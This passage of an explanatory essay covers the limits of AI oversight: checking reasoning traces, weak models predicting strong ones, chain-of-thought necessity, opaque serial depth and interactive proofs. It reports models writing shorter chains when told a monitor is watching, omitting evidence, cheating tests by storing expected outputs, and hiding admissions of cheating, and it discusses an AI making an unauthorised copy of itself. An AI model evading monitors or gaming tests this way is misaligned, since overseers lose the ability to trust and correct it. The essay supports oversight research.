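
However, their experiments fit the idealised model. On networks with five stages, a small transformer trained to write out a full search, including wrong turns, always found a valid route. One trained to write only shortest routes almost never did. It seemed to guess at every junction, which would succeed 1 time in 768. Three open-weight models with 32 billion parameters needed roughly a thousand tokens to do better than chance. Once the chains of reasoning were long enough, running more of them in parallel became the more efficient way to improve accuracy further.

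Ten chains can split the serial work of checking a trace because each can start from a different written line and check only the gap that follows. When chains vote on a bare answer, each one has to do the whole task, with no written lines to start from.

### Noticing that something is missing

In the shuffle example, a checker can tell that lines are missing because the instructions list eight shuffles and the trace has only two lines. In an ordinary argument, the checker first has to notice that steps are missing.

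Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested this with explanations of moral judgements about images. Each explanation was either sound or had one error. To create an omission, the researchers removed a sentence that the judgement depended on and edited the text around the gap so that it read smoothly. They showed each of 800 people one explanation and asked whether it contained an error, then gave six AI models the same task.

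| Explanation | People who reported an error | Detection rates of the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | – |
| Missing premise or step | 39.4% | 30–68% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 70–94% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 50–88% |

A reader can point to a contradiction or an invented detail in the text, but not to an omission. Omissions were also the most common flaw in explanations that the models wrote without interference, appearing in roughly 56–68% of them.

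Repeating the check did not solve the problem. When Park and colleagues ran the model check five times on each explanation, it caught every contradiction all five times but missed 58% of the omissions all five times, so no vote over those runs could have caught them. The wording of the instructions made more difference. With a generic prompt, the model found 31% of omissions, and with a prompt that described the types of error, it found 79%. Both prompts led to false alarms on 20% of sound explanations. With a prompt aimed specifically at omissions, the model found 90% but raised false alarms on half of the sound explanations.

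Computational depth is probably not the cause here, because one missing sentence in a moral argument rarely hides a long calculation. Some participants may also have found the missing premise too obvious to state. The study gives a separate reason to require complete traces in a strict format. When a premise is missing in the numbered format from the previous section, a step cites a line that doesn't exist, and even a one-pass checker can detect that.

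## Can a weaker model simulate or predict a stronger one?

An overseer with no trace to check must work out the stronger model's answer from the question alone. The TC0 bound is the same for both models, so it can't settle whether a smaller model can do this. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) points out that arguments from TC0 ≠ NC1 don't show how fast the number of layers must grow as a task gains steps.

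### One more layer or far more width

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) proved the result mentioned earlier about applying functions one after another in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*. In their version of the task, the prompt contains L tables, and the model has to look up one entry in each, with each result determining which entry to look up next. Here is an example with three tables of cities and the query "4, 7".

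| Lookup | Entry the model needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | Rome |
| Table 1 | Rome | Oslo |
| Table 2 | 4, Oslo | Lima |
| Table 3 | 7, Lima | Quito |

The prompt gives these in the opposite order, with table 3 first, then table 2, table 1, the start and finally the query. A transformer with four layers can do the four lookups at the last position in the text, one per layer. It needs only one attention head, short vectors and about log n bits per number. In general, L + 1 layers are enough for L tables. Chen and colleagues proved that a text-generating transformer with L layers fails whenever

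H × d × p ≤ n^(1/2^(4L))

n is the length of the prompt, H is the number of attention heads in each layer, d is the length of the vector that each head handles, and p is the number of bits per number. The product Hdp is, up to a small constant factor, the number of bits that one part of the text can send to a single position in one layer. It is 65,536 for a model with 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number. A model with one layer fewer can succeed only if Hdp grows as a power of n, whereas the deeper model needs only a power of log n. The proof doesn't rely on any conjecture.

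The proof treats the tables as if different people held them. Each layer is a round of messages. People later in the text question people earlier in the text and receive replies of at most 2Hdp bits for each token the questioner holds. The people who reply forget the questions before the next round, because a text-generating transformer never passes information from later tokens to earlier ones. The tables are so large that the replies describe only a small part of them. Chen and colleagues show, round by round, that many versions of the tables still to come produce identical replies. After L rounds, the person who must answer can't distinguish between two versions of the last table that require different answers.

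The theorem excludes almost nothing at realistic prompt lengths. The exponent is 1/16 for one layer and 1/256 for two, so even with one layer, the theorem applies to the model with 65,536 bits only when the prompt has at least 2^256 tokens. The result also depends on which direction the model reads. If every position can attend to the whole prompt, including the query at the end, the model can combine the tables' entries in parallel, and about 2 log L layers are enough. An overseer that only gives verdicts doesn't have to generate text, so its developers could let it read in both directions.

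Many recent models save computation by replacing some attention layers with linear attention, which condenses the earlier text into a summary of fixed size. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) proves that L − 1 full attention layers can't compose L functions, even when 2^(3L²) linear layers follow each of them. For L = 2, this means that 4,096 linear layers can't replace one full layer. Differences in numerical precision can also affect what models can compute. According to *Complexity-theoretic tradeoffs between precision and expressivity in transformers* (2026), a transformer with one layer, one head and a single number per value needs at least m/2 bits of precision to test whether two m-bit strings are equal.

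These bounds do not automatically extend to every task with several steps. *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (2026) proves a similar bound for state-space models, an alternative to transformers, and warns that rewriting a computation as a series of explicit tables can make the input exponentially longer. The bound then implies little about the original task.

Experiments on small models indicate how much accuracy drops when a model has too few layers. Yang and colleagues tested models on strings of alternating blocks. In theory, ten blocks require eight layers. Accuracy was 12% with five layers, 49% with six, 77% with seven and 96% with eight. An overseer one layer short may therefore still be right most of the time, but one three layers short is nearly useless on this task.

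### Running the larger model step by step

A shallow overseer can make up for missing layers by writing out intermediate steps. Chen and colleagues show that a single-layer transformer can follow all L tables if it writes down each result. A small transformer can also simulate a whole stronger model this way. Running a transformer takes polynomial time, and a transformer with a long enough chain of thought can carry out any polynomial-time procedure described in its input. If that input contains the stronger model's weights and the question it was given, the small transformer can calculate every intermediate value and reach the same output. If the stronger model samples its tokens at random, the overseer also needs the random numbers it used.

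This takes too much computation to be useful for oversight. To illustrate with assumed round numbers, suppose the stronger model has 100 billion weights, the overseer has 1 billion, and each performs two arithmetic operations per weight for every token it writes. Suppose also that both models write 100 tokens per second, and that the overseer can record one of the stronger model's operations with each token it writes.

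| | Stronger model | Overseer simulating it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens written, for one token of the answer | 1 | 200 billion |
| Arithmetic operations | 200 billion | 4 × 10^20 |
| Time | 0.01 seconds | 63 years |
| Time for a trace of 10,000 tokens | 100 seconds | 630,000 years |

The overseer does two billion times as much arithmetic as the model it simulates. The assumptions behind this figure understate the arithmetic, because the known constructions need dozens to thousands of tokens per operation at this scale. The table also leaves out the computation needed to attend to a prompt that contains 100 billion weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the stronger model directly with a tiny fraction of the computation.

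A cheaper method divides the computation among many calls to a small transformer. Yu and Alman (2025), in *Two Heads Are Better than One*, start with a large transformer that has L layers, H heads per layer and an input of N tokens. The small one has L′ layers and H′ heads and accepts only M tokens at a time, along with whatever weights the calling program supplies. They prove that about

(N/M)² × HL/(H′L′)

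calls reproduce the large model's output, ignoring a constant factor. For an input of 10,000 tokens, a small model of equal depth and with as many heads that accepts 100 tokens needs about 10,000 calls. Each call compares 100² pairs of tokens, so together they make 100 million comparisons, exactly as many as the large model makes. The calls can run in parallel within about L rounds, but the method does not reduce the total work. "Small" here also refers mainly to the length of the input, not to a lack of skill or knowledge.

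When the vectors that attention compares don't differ much from one another, the number of calls falls from about (N/M)² to about N/M, or 100 in the example. Yu and Alman also argue that the worst case requires about (N/M)² calls, because attention takes about N² time under standard assumptions. The key assumption is the strong exponential time hypothesis, which implies the exponential time hypothesis. The exponential time hypothesis was refuted in October 2026, so the strong version is false too and no longer supports this lower bound, but the simulation doesn't depend on the bound.

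Even if simulating the stronger model required no compute, the overseer would still have to do its main job of detecting mistakes and any attempt to mislead, because the simulation would reproduce them without flagging them.

### Imitating the trace

An overseer may need only a quick guess at what the stronger model would write, rather than an exact simulation. The Depth theorem of He et al. limits such guessing by a shallow imitator, meaning any constant-depth procedure that receives the question and produces its own trace. This includes running a transformer a fixed number of times.

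The theorem uses total variation distance to compare the imitator's traces with the model's. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to the same set of traces.

| Trace | Probability that the model writes it | Probability that the imitator writes it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 20% |
| B | 30% | 30% |
| C | 20% | 50% |

The distance is 0.3, because the two differ by 30 percentage points on trace A and by no more than that on any combination of traces. It would be 0 if the columns were identical and 1 if the two never wrote the same trace. Averaging this distance over all questions gives the imitation error, and the theorem is

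accuracy of the model − ceiling of the task ≤ imitation error

He and colleagues prove this by having the model answer from the imitator's trace instead of its own. The swap lowers accuracy by at most the imitation error. But the imitator followed by one forward pass is still a shallow procedure, so its accuracy can't exceed the ceiling.

Suppose a model gets 90% of long random lists of A5 shuffles right. If TC0 ≠ NC1, any shallow imitator gets at most about 1/60 of them right, or 1.7%, so its imitation error is at least about 0.88. The imitator therefore writes the same trace as the model at most about 12% of the time, even if we pair the two models' random choices as favourably as possible.

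Predicting only the answer is just as hard here. A one-pass overseer can predict the model's answer on at most 11.7% of the lists. The model is wrong on only 10% of the lists, so an overseer that predicted its answer on a share q would itself be correct on at least q − 10%, and a one-pass overseer can be correct on at most 1.7%.

Differences in style can't account for the imitation error. If a shallow procedure can fill in parts of the trace, such as stock phrases, from the remaining text, the theorem holds for that remaining text alone. He and colleagues also cover models that do serious reasoning only some of the time. If a shallow procedure could have written the trace on all but a share λ of the questions, the model's accuracy is at most the ceiling plus λ. On at least 88% of its lists, the A5 model must therefore do work that no shallow procedure could do.

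However, the theorem gives no limit for a task with a ceiling of 1, and nobody knows the ceiling for most practical tasks, including competition mathematics. The theorem also doesn't apply to an overseer that writes its own chain of thought, if that chain gets longer as the question does.

### Why prediction has no general shortcut

For overseers that do reason at length, the relevant limit comes from the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. It shows that computers can solve more problems when they have substantially more time. For example, some problems can be solved in n³ steps, where n is the length of the input, but no method can solve them in n² steps.

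The proof also explains why prediction is hard. Suppose a predictor could determine whether any program will output yes or no on a given input, in much less time than the program is allowed. We could then write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and input and outputs the opposite answer. This program would finish within its time limit because the predictor is fast, and the prediction would be wrong, so no such predictor can exist.

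The argument also applies to transformers. An overseer that writes about n tokens performs roughly n² operations, since each new token attends to all the earlier ones. A stronger model that writes n³ tokens can run a program for n³ steps, so some stronger models give answers that this overseer can't always predict. Memorised hints don't solve the problem. Chen and colleagues mention a version of the theorem in which the computer with less running time gets extra information for each input length, and that computer still fails as long as the information is much shorter than the input.

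This rules out a prediction method that works for every model, but real models are not contrary programs, and an overseer may be able to predict many of them. The overseer may also need only a rough forecast. For example, we can be confident that a strong chess program will beat a beginner even if we can't predict the program's moves.

Verification avoids the problem because the time hierarchy theorem limits what an overseer can compute from the question alone, and a verifier also has the trace. Once the contrary program has run, a shallow checker can use the full trace to confirm the answer that the predictor got wrong. The checker still has to read all n³ steps, but it can do so in parallel, so it saves waiting time more than total work. It also doesn't have to predict which trace the model will write. A theorem may have thousands of valid proofs, but the verifier only has to test the one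 it receives.

### Repeated calls to a weak model

An overseer's developers can also put a weak model inside a program, called a harness or scaffold, that calls the model many times and keeps track of the results. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) shows how much a scaffold can add when the model does almost nothing.

Their example is deciding whether one point in a network can be reached from another by following one-way links. The model only determines whether a link leads directly from one given point to another, which is a lookup in AC0. The harness keeps lists of all the points reached so far and those reached in the latest round. In each round, it queries the model about links from the latest points to every point not yet reached. Suppose links lead from A to B, from A to C and from B to D. Starting at A, the first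 round finds B and C, and the second finds D. When a round finds nothing new, the harness stops and checks whether the destination is among the points reached.

For a network of N points, this takes at most N² questions and about 3N bits of memory, or up to a million questions and about 3,000 bits for 1,000 points. If TC0 does not contain NL, the same model can't solve the problem for every network on its own, even if it first writes about log n tokens.

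The harness does all the serial work, which is useful for oversight because people can inspect a short search program much more easily than a neural network. But its developers must know which procedure to write, which they do for route-finding but not for a stronger model whose methods nobody understands. The theorem also assumes that the model answers every lookup correctly. If it made one mistake per thousand lookups, a million lookups would produce about 1,000 mistakes, and a single invented link can make the search report a route that doesn't exist.

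In experiments published in October 2026, Gai and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to work without its harness. They used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, on competition mathematics. The harness arranged calls to the model in a tree. The lowest calls each attempted the problem, and each higher call wrote a new solution based on several below it. They then trained a copy of the model, the student, on transcripts of successful runs to write out the whole process in a single response.

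| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, one attempt | about 31% |
| Same-size student trained on the transcripts | about 36% |
| Qwen3-1.7B in the harness, 85 calls | 43.6% |

Training more of the student's weights barely helped, but using a student with 4 billion parameters closed the gap. Smaller experiments on bracket matching and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban gave similar results. Students of the same size performed worse than the harness even with twenty times as many transcripts, while larger students came closer and sometimes did better than it. In a test on arithmetic expressions with 20 operations, a model without a harness caught up once its training covered at least 19 of the 20 steps.

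Gai and colleagues attribute the gap to the student's limited expressive power, but their theorem doesn't establish this for the mathematics experiment. The theorem covers students that write only about log n tokens, whereas this student wrote a whole transcript, which gave it far more serial steps. The student may instead have had trouble learning from such long texts, since its accuracy collapsed when the trees had three levels of merging. Another possible explanation is that a larger model is better at mathematics.

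More calls also don't guarantee better answers. Gai and colleagues put QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model trained to write olympiad proofs, in a similar harness. It did not do clearly better with five to seven calls than with one, but it did with 40. The full transcript of the 40-call run was about 1.4 million tokens, more than five times the model's context window.

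## How much reasoning can the stronger model do without writing it down?

An overseer can confirm every step of a trace and still not know how the stronger model found its answer. In the shuffle example, a model with enough layers could work out the final arrangement in one forward pass, then write eight correct lines that played no part in finding it. The trace would be valid, because each line follows from the one above, but not faithful, because it wouldn't describe the reasoning that produced the answer.

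For a mathematical answer, validity is enough, since correct steps establish the result however the model reached it. Faithfulness matters when the overseer wants to know the model's reasons. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that on one set of health questions, a change researchers made to the test shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave reasons that looked independent of the change.

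Expressivity theory can't reveal a model's reasons, but it does limit how much work the model can do outside the trace.

### Erasing the chain

One test is to let a model finish its chain of thought, replace the chain with something uninformative and make the model answer at once. He and colleagues call their result about this test the Necessity theorem. Let Φ be any shallow procedure that writes the replacement without reading the chain, for instance by writing dots or repeating the question. Then, for every transformer and every task,

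accuracy of the model after Φ ≤ ceiling of the task

where the ceiling is the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach. The model therefore loses at least the difference between its usual accuracy and the ceiling. The proof is short. Writing the chain may have taken thousands of forward passes, but nothing from them survives the replacement. Only Φ and one last forward pass are left, and together they form a constant-depth circuit. The training method makes no difference.

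He and colleagues tested this on small transformers that had learned to multiply A5 shuffles with a chain. These models got every list right, up to the longest tested, 128 shuffles. When filler, random tokens or a fixed template replaced the chain, their accuracy was between 1.48% and 1.88%, about the same as guessing (1.67%). Models still needed the chain after reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. Those trained this way on lists of 32 shuffles were right 71–80% of the time with their chains and 1.4–1.9% without them.

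The researchers also erased the chains of four open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the models' accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points. On AIME, a harder American contest, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points on one year's problems and 69 on another's. The theorem doesn't predict the size of these drops, because nobody knows the benchmarks' ceilings.

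The four models still solved 13–33% of MATH-500 without their chains of thought, and the largest model solved the most. For those problems, a written solution may be an explanation that the model did not need to reach the answer.

### What a drop in accuracy leaves open

Erasing shows that the model was using information in the chain, but not that the words mean what they seem to mean. A model could write each arrangement in a private code, with "A" standing for object C and "C" for object A, and erasing the coded chain would lower its accuracy just as much. He and colleagues point out that their theorems don't require the chain to be faithful or even readable.

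A drop in accuracy when the chain is erased also doesn't show that the task needs a chain. Small transformers that learned to add numbers modulo 60 with a chain could only guess when it was erased, but models trained without a chain did the same sums correctly in one pass. A model that has always had a chain may never learn to solve the task without one.

Finally, a chain can contain all the serial work and still omit something important. Deciding to follow a hint, or to favour the answer a user seems to want, may take very little computation. If it fits into one forward pass, the model doesn't have to write it down.

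### Why dots add width and not depth

Suppose a model with 32 layers writes 1,000 dots before it answers. Because every token is known in advance to be a dot, the model could process all 1,000 positions at the same time, and the longest series of dependent layers is still 32. Like the blank tokens described earlier, the dots only let the model do more work in parallel, so the ceiling still applies. He and colleagues conclude that filler tokens can replace a chain only on tasks whose ceiling is one.

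Reasoning that a model does silently while writing other text has a similar limit. At every position, the model stores intermediate results from each layer, and later positions can use them. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) call these results "depth-frozen" in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*. Results only move up through the layers, so each step that builds on a hidden result uses at least one more layer. A 32-layer model can therefore take at most 32 such steps before it has to write a result down, however much other text it produces.

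Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, base their case for reading models' chains of thought on this. They liken written reasoning to a model's internal activations because reinforcement learning shapes both only indirectly, through their effect on the final answer. A chain may therefore contain things that training discourages in the answer, such as an intention to misbehave.

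### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) make this argument quantitative in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They represent a model's whole computation as one circuit and mark the points that people can read, normally the tokens. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path from one readable point to the next.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues count gates rather than layers, because researchers disagree about what counts as a layer. A gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger one, or applies a reasonably smooth function to a single number. Adding up k numbers takes about log k gates in a row, because the circuit adds them in pairs. The depth of a network is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function, among circuits whose size is polynomial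 in the number of parameters. As with the ceiling, the size limit rules out gigantic lookup tables.

The worked example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit ends with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Part of the network | Multiply by weights | Add four numbers | ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | – | 1 | 2 |
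| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | – | 3 |

The first layer has only one input, so it has nothing to add up. The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

For the Gemma 3 models, Google's open-weight family, the same method gives these results at the longest input each model accepts.

| Model | Opaque serial depth, at most |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 |
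| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 |

These are upper bounds. Finding the shallowest equivalent circuit is generally infeasible, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues counted the depth of one circuit that works, and another could be much shallower. Their automatic calculator gives figures about 28% higher because it misses some simplifications. Much of the depth of 4,490 comes from adding up long lists of numbers, so it does not amount to 4,490 steps of reasoning. A trained model may also use only a small part of the depth it has.

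The method is most useful for comparing designs. In the next table, L is the number of layers (50 in the example), D the length of the vectors (4,096), T the number of tokens (8,192) and C the number of reasoning steps (1,000). The example ignores constant factors.

| Design | Opaque serial depth grows with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with a written chain | L × (log T + log D) | 1,250 |
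| Recurrent network, which passes a hidden state from token to token | (L + T) × log D | about 99,000 |
| Transformer that reasons in vectors instead of tokens | L × C × (log T + log D) | 1.25 million |

The formula for the written chain does not include C. Even if a model reasons for a million tokens, the longest hidden stretch is still one forward pass. If the model can also store unreadable memories, work on them later and store the results again, the hidden stretch has no bound in terms of L, D and T.

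### What counts as readable

All these numbers depend on which points people can read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing this by checking how well a reader of the text answers questions about the model's reasoning, or by looking at what training optimised the text for. A model that learned to imitate human writing will probably use words in their usual senses, but heavy training for results alone makes this less likely. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cite work showing that transformers can in principle hide computation in ordinary-looking text without detection.

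Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has developed the second test into a fixed rule. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), a point in the computation counts as readable if it meets three conditions:

- The model first learned to produce its outputs there by imitating material that people understand, such as text, code or images.
- Later training has not added new kinds of output, such as vectors or invented tokens.
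- Nobody has changed the model so that it treats the outputs as a different type of data.

The third condition excludes text that might look like reasoning but is really a code for the model's internal vectors. Such text would result if developers trained a translator to turn the vectors into English paragraphs and back without loss, and placed it between two forward passes.

The rule gives the following results, relative to the depth of a single forward pass.

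| Design | Opaque depth |
|---|---|
| Written chain of any length | 1× |
| Written chain that training has made hard to understand | 1× |
| Text diffusion, which revises a whole draft repeatedly and passes on only tokens | 1× |
| All layers repeated k times before each token | k× |
| 1,000 steps of reasoning in vectors | 1,000× |
| 1,000 steps of reasoning in invented tokens | 1,000× |

The second row shows a drawback of using a rule that developers can apply before training begins. Sheffield and colleagues considered requiring that a model reason equally well when another system paraphrases its chain of thought, which would expose many private codes. They rejected this requirement for the main definition because nobody can test it until the model exists.

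Redwood's circuits also use more powerful gates, up to 10^26 per circuit. Each gate can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, so it can combine several simple operations. Sheffield and colleagues calculate a depth of at most 1,922 for the 26 layers of Gemma 3 1B (73 for each of 22 layers and 79 for each of the other four), less than half of Google's figure for the whole model. Depths are therefore meaningful mainly when compared with others calculated the same way. By Redwood's count, no open-weight model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and depth has grown slowly in recent years.

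The depth measure also gives some odd results. Some recurrent networks, such as Mamba, have an equivalent parallel form, so their depth is only moderately higher than a transformer's even when they run one token at a time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a high depth because it performs long series of very small calculations, and Sheffield and colleagues regard counting these as a flaw in their definition.

### Reasoning in vectors

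Latent reasoning is reasoning that a model does in vectors rather than in text. As He and colleagues note, a fixed number of latent steps doesn't raise the limit on what the model can compute, because the whole procedure still has constant depth. Latent reasoning becomes powerful when the number of steps grows with the length of the input.

Xu and Sato's *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2026) shows that latent steps can then be much more efficient than written ones. Combining 1,024 shuffles in pairs takes 1,023 multiplications, done in ten rounds. A written chain that does this needs about one token per multiplication. Latent reasoning needs about one step per round, provided the model is large enough to hold all of a round's results at once. In general, the number of written tokens grows with the size of the circuit that performs the computation, and the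 number of latent steps grows with its depth.

Written chains have an advantage of their own, because the model samples tokens at random. Xu and Sato show that this randomness lets the model estimate how many solutions some problems have, even where deterministic latent reasoning can't feasibly count them.

The full-bandwidth transformer by Wang and colleagues combines text with latent reasoning. It writes ordinary tokens, but feeds each one back into the bottom layer along with the vector the top layer just computed. A token carries about 17 bits, while a vector of 2,000 16-bit numbers can hold 32,000. This adds less than 1% to the computation per token. Full-bandwidth models with a billion parameters roughly matched or nearly matched standard ones trained on 1.5 times as much text, and they often wrote shorter reasoning.

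Wang and colleagues say that their design adds no depth beyond a constant factor, while Sheffield and colleagues count it as a very large increase. The two statements are compatible because writing T tokens with L layers involves about T × L layers in sequence, with or without the added vectors. In a standard transformer, the sequence passes through a readable token after every L layers, but the added vectors allow a path to run through the whole text without passing through any readable token.

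So far the models seem to use little of this capacity. During training, Wang and colleagues processed each text several times, feeding the vectors from one pass into the next. After three passes, further passes hardly changed the vectors. This suggests that hidden chains of reasoning on ordinary text are only about three passes long. Training on problems that reward long hidden reasoning could lengthen them.

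### Where frontier models stand

In September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra uses recurrent depth, which means it runs some of its layers more than once per token. Several safety researchers worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, according to *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026). Once a model has a loop, its developers can make the model deeper by running the loop more times.

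OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the company's current models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". That rules out hidden reasoning over thousands of steps. But outsiders don't know GPT-4's depth, and Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models, an increase they consider equivalent to years of ordinary growth.

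When OpenAI prevented Astra from reasoning before it answered, it completed a far wider range of tasks than its predecessors, including tasks that require an immediate number and so leave no room for working elsewhere in the answer. OpenAI adds that tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest a roughly tenfold increase in Astra's time horizon without a chain of thought. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's horizon without a chain of thought between eight minutes and an hour, most likely 15 to 40 minutes, but warns that its benchmark has too few long tasks for a precise figure.

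These minutes don't measure serial depth, because a model can recall from training or do in parallel many things that a person does one after another. If depth rose at most threefold and the time horizon tenfold, much of the gain probably came from making better use of each layer. Opaque serial depth limits what a model could do without writing it down, and models can improve a great deal without reaching that limit.

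The causes are disputed. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain why Astra can control what appears in its chain of thought better than earlier models could. It found that this control increased along with the ability to work without a chain. Sheffield and colleagues, who have only public information, think greater depth may have contributed significantly to the decline in how much Astra's chains reveal.

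That decline came mostly from shorter chains. In OpenAI's tests, Astra wrote empty or nearly empty chains more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and left out evidence that the monitoring model needed. Most of the difference disappeared when both models wrote long chains. In one test, telling Astra that a monitor would read its chain could lead it to write less. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides necessary reasoning in unrelated text, and infers that evasion may be largely limited to misbehaviour that needs no chain. Even so, *astra is hard to monitor* quotes Pachocki as writing that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing".

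### Short reasons are the easiest to leave out

Some kinds of misbehaviour require long planning. Sheffield and colleagues give the example of an AI setting up an unauthorised copy of itself inside a company, for which it would have to develop a strategy and revise it repeatedly. A model with low opaque depth would have to write much of that work in its chain of thought. Complexity theory partly supports this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, under widely believed conjectures, low-depth circuits cannot do the planning required in a standard model of step-by-step decisions.

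Thinking of a way to cheat on a test can take hardly any serial work. For example, a model that has to write a program may notice that it can pass the test by storing the expected outputs.

Training can remove such ideas from the chain of thought even when it doesn't target the chain. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports small experiments in which penalising a model for admitting in its answer to a form of cheating also removed the admission from its chain of thought.

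A penalty like this doesn't change a model's architecture, so its opaque serial depth is the same before and after training. A developer who tracked only that number would not notice that the model had stopped mentioning its cheating.

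## Can questioning the stronger model make up for a weak checker?

A complete trace helps an overseer only if the overseer can read it, and some claims have no known evidence short enough to read, such as the claim that a list of conditions on true/false variables has no solution. A solver can prove this by resolution, which repeatedly combines two conditions into a new one until it reaches a contradiction. For example, it derives "y" from "x or y" and "not x or y". Czerner, Krauss and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* that these proofs can be exponentially longer than the original list. Another format might be shorter, but most researchers doubt that every unsolvable list has a short certificate that a computer could check quickly, because that would make NP equal to coNP.

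An overseer can sometimes settle such a claim by asking questions. In an interactive proof, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985, a weak verifier exchanges messages with a powerful prover that it doesn't trust, then accepts or rejects the prover's claim. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, state the two requirements as follows:

- Completeness: if the claim is true, an honest prover gets the verifier to accept with probability at least 1 − ε_c.
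- Soundness: if the claim is false, the verifier rejects with probability at least 1 − ε_s, whatever the prover does.

The two error rates must add up to less than one, and repetition can then make both tiny. If a verifier always accepts true claims but a liar can fool it half the time, the liar's chance of fooling it in all of 20 independent repetitions is about one in a million.

The verifier has to choose its questions at random. If the prover could predict them, it could write down the questions and answers beforehand, and the exchange would be no more powerful than an ordinary certificate. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) notes that a verifier using random questions can confirm claims not known to be in NP.

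### Catching a false count

The sum-check protocol lets a verifier confirm how many solutions a condition has. Take the condition "(x or y) and z". Three of the eight ways to set the variables satisfy it. Suppose a dishonest prover claims that none do.

The verifier first turns the condition into a polynomial, writing 1 for true and 0 for false. "x or y" becomes x + y − xy, and "and" becomes multiplication, which gives

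g(x, y, z) = (x + y − xy)z

The sum of g over all eight settings is the number of solutions. A verifier could add eight terms itself, but a condition with 50 variables has about 10^15 settings.

In the first round, the prover sums g over y and z and sends the result as a formula in x. The correct formula is 1 + x. The verifier checks that the formula's values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to the claimed total, here 1 + 2 = 3. It then substitutes a random number from 0 to 100 for x, say 2, so the prover has to defend the claim that the remaining sum is 1 + 2 = 3. The next two rounds treat y and z the same way. All arithmetic is modulo 101, although the table leaves the small negative numbers as they are.

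| Round | Random number | Honest formula | Its value there | Dishonest formula | Its value there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x = 2 | 1 + x | 3 | 1 − 2x | −3 |
| 2 | y = 5 | 2 − y | −3 | −1 − y | −6 |
| 3 | z = 4 | −3z | −12 | −6z | −24 |

The dishonest prover passes the test in every round. Its first formula gives 1 + (−1) = 0, its second gives −1 + (−2) = −3, and its third gives 0 + (−6) = −6. But at the end the verifier itself computes g(2, 5, 4) = (2 + 5 − 10) × 4 = −12, which matches the honest prover's last value but not the dishonest prover's.

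A liar has to send a wrong formula in the first round, because the correct one doesn't give the total it claimed. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so the wrong formula agrees with the correct one at no more than one of the 101 numbers. Unless the verifier picks that number, the liar has another false claim to defend. Over three rounds, the liar goes undetected with probability at most 3/101. With a modulus near 2^61, that bound falls to about one in 10^18.

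The method works only because the verifier can evaluate g at numbers such as 2 and 5, which don't stand for true or false. This is a problem when part of the computation is a human judgment.

### Efficient provers

In 1990 Adi Shamir extended earlier work on sum-check to prove that IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems with interactive proofs in which the verifier runs in polynomial time. The verifier can therefore confirm the result of any computation that needs only polynomial memory. But for a computation that uses S cells of memory, the original protocols need a prover that runs for at least about 2^(S log S) steps, according to Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP = PSPACE*. No AI system could run that many steps for interesting values of S.

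Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum solved this problem for shallow computations. Their protocol starts with a claim about a circuit's output. Each run of sum-check turns a claim about one layer of gates into a claim about the layer below, until the last claim is about the input, and the verifier can check that directly. For a circuit with T gates and depth D, the prover needs time polynomial in T. The verifier needs time of about n + D for an input of length n, ignoring logarithmic factors. For circuits with sufficiently regular wiring, Thaler's *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (2013) reduced the prover's work to a constant multiple of the work needed to evaluate the circuit.

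This suits the shuffle problem, because combining a million shuffles in pairs takes only 20 rounds. It also covers some claims that something doesn't exist. *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldreich, 2018) presents simple protocols for proving that a network contains no group of t points that are all linked to each other. A network of 1,000 points has about eight trillion groups of five, but the verifier's time is almost proportional to the size of the network.

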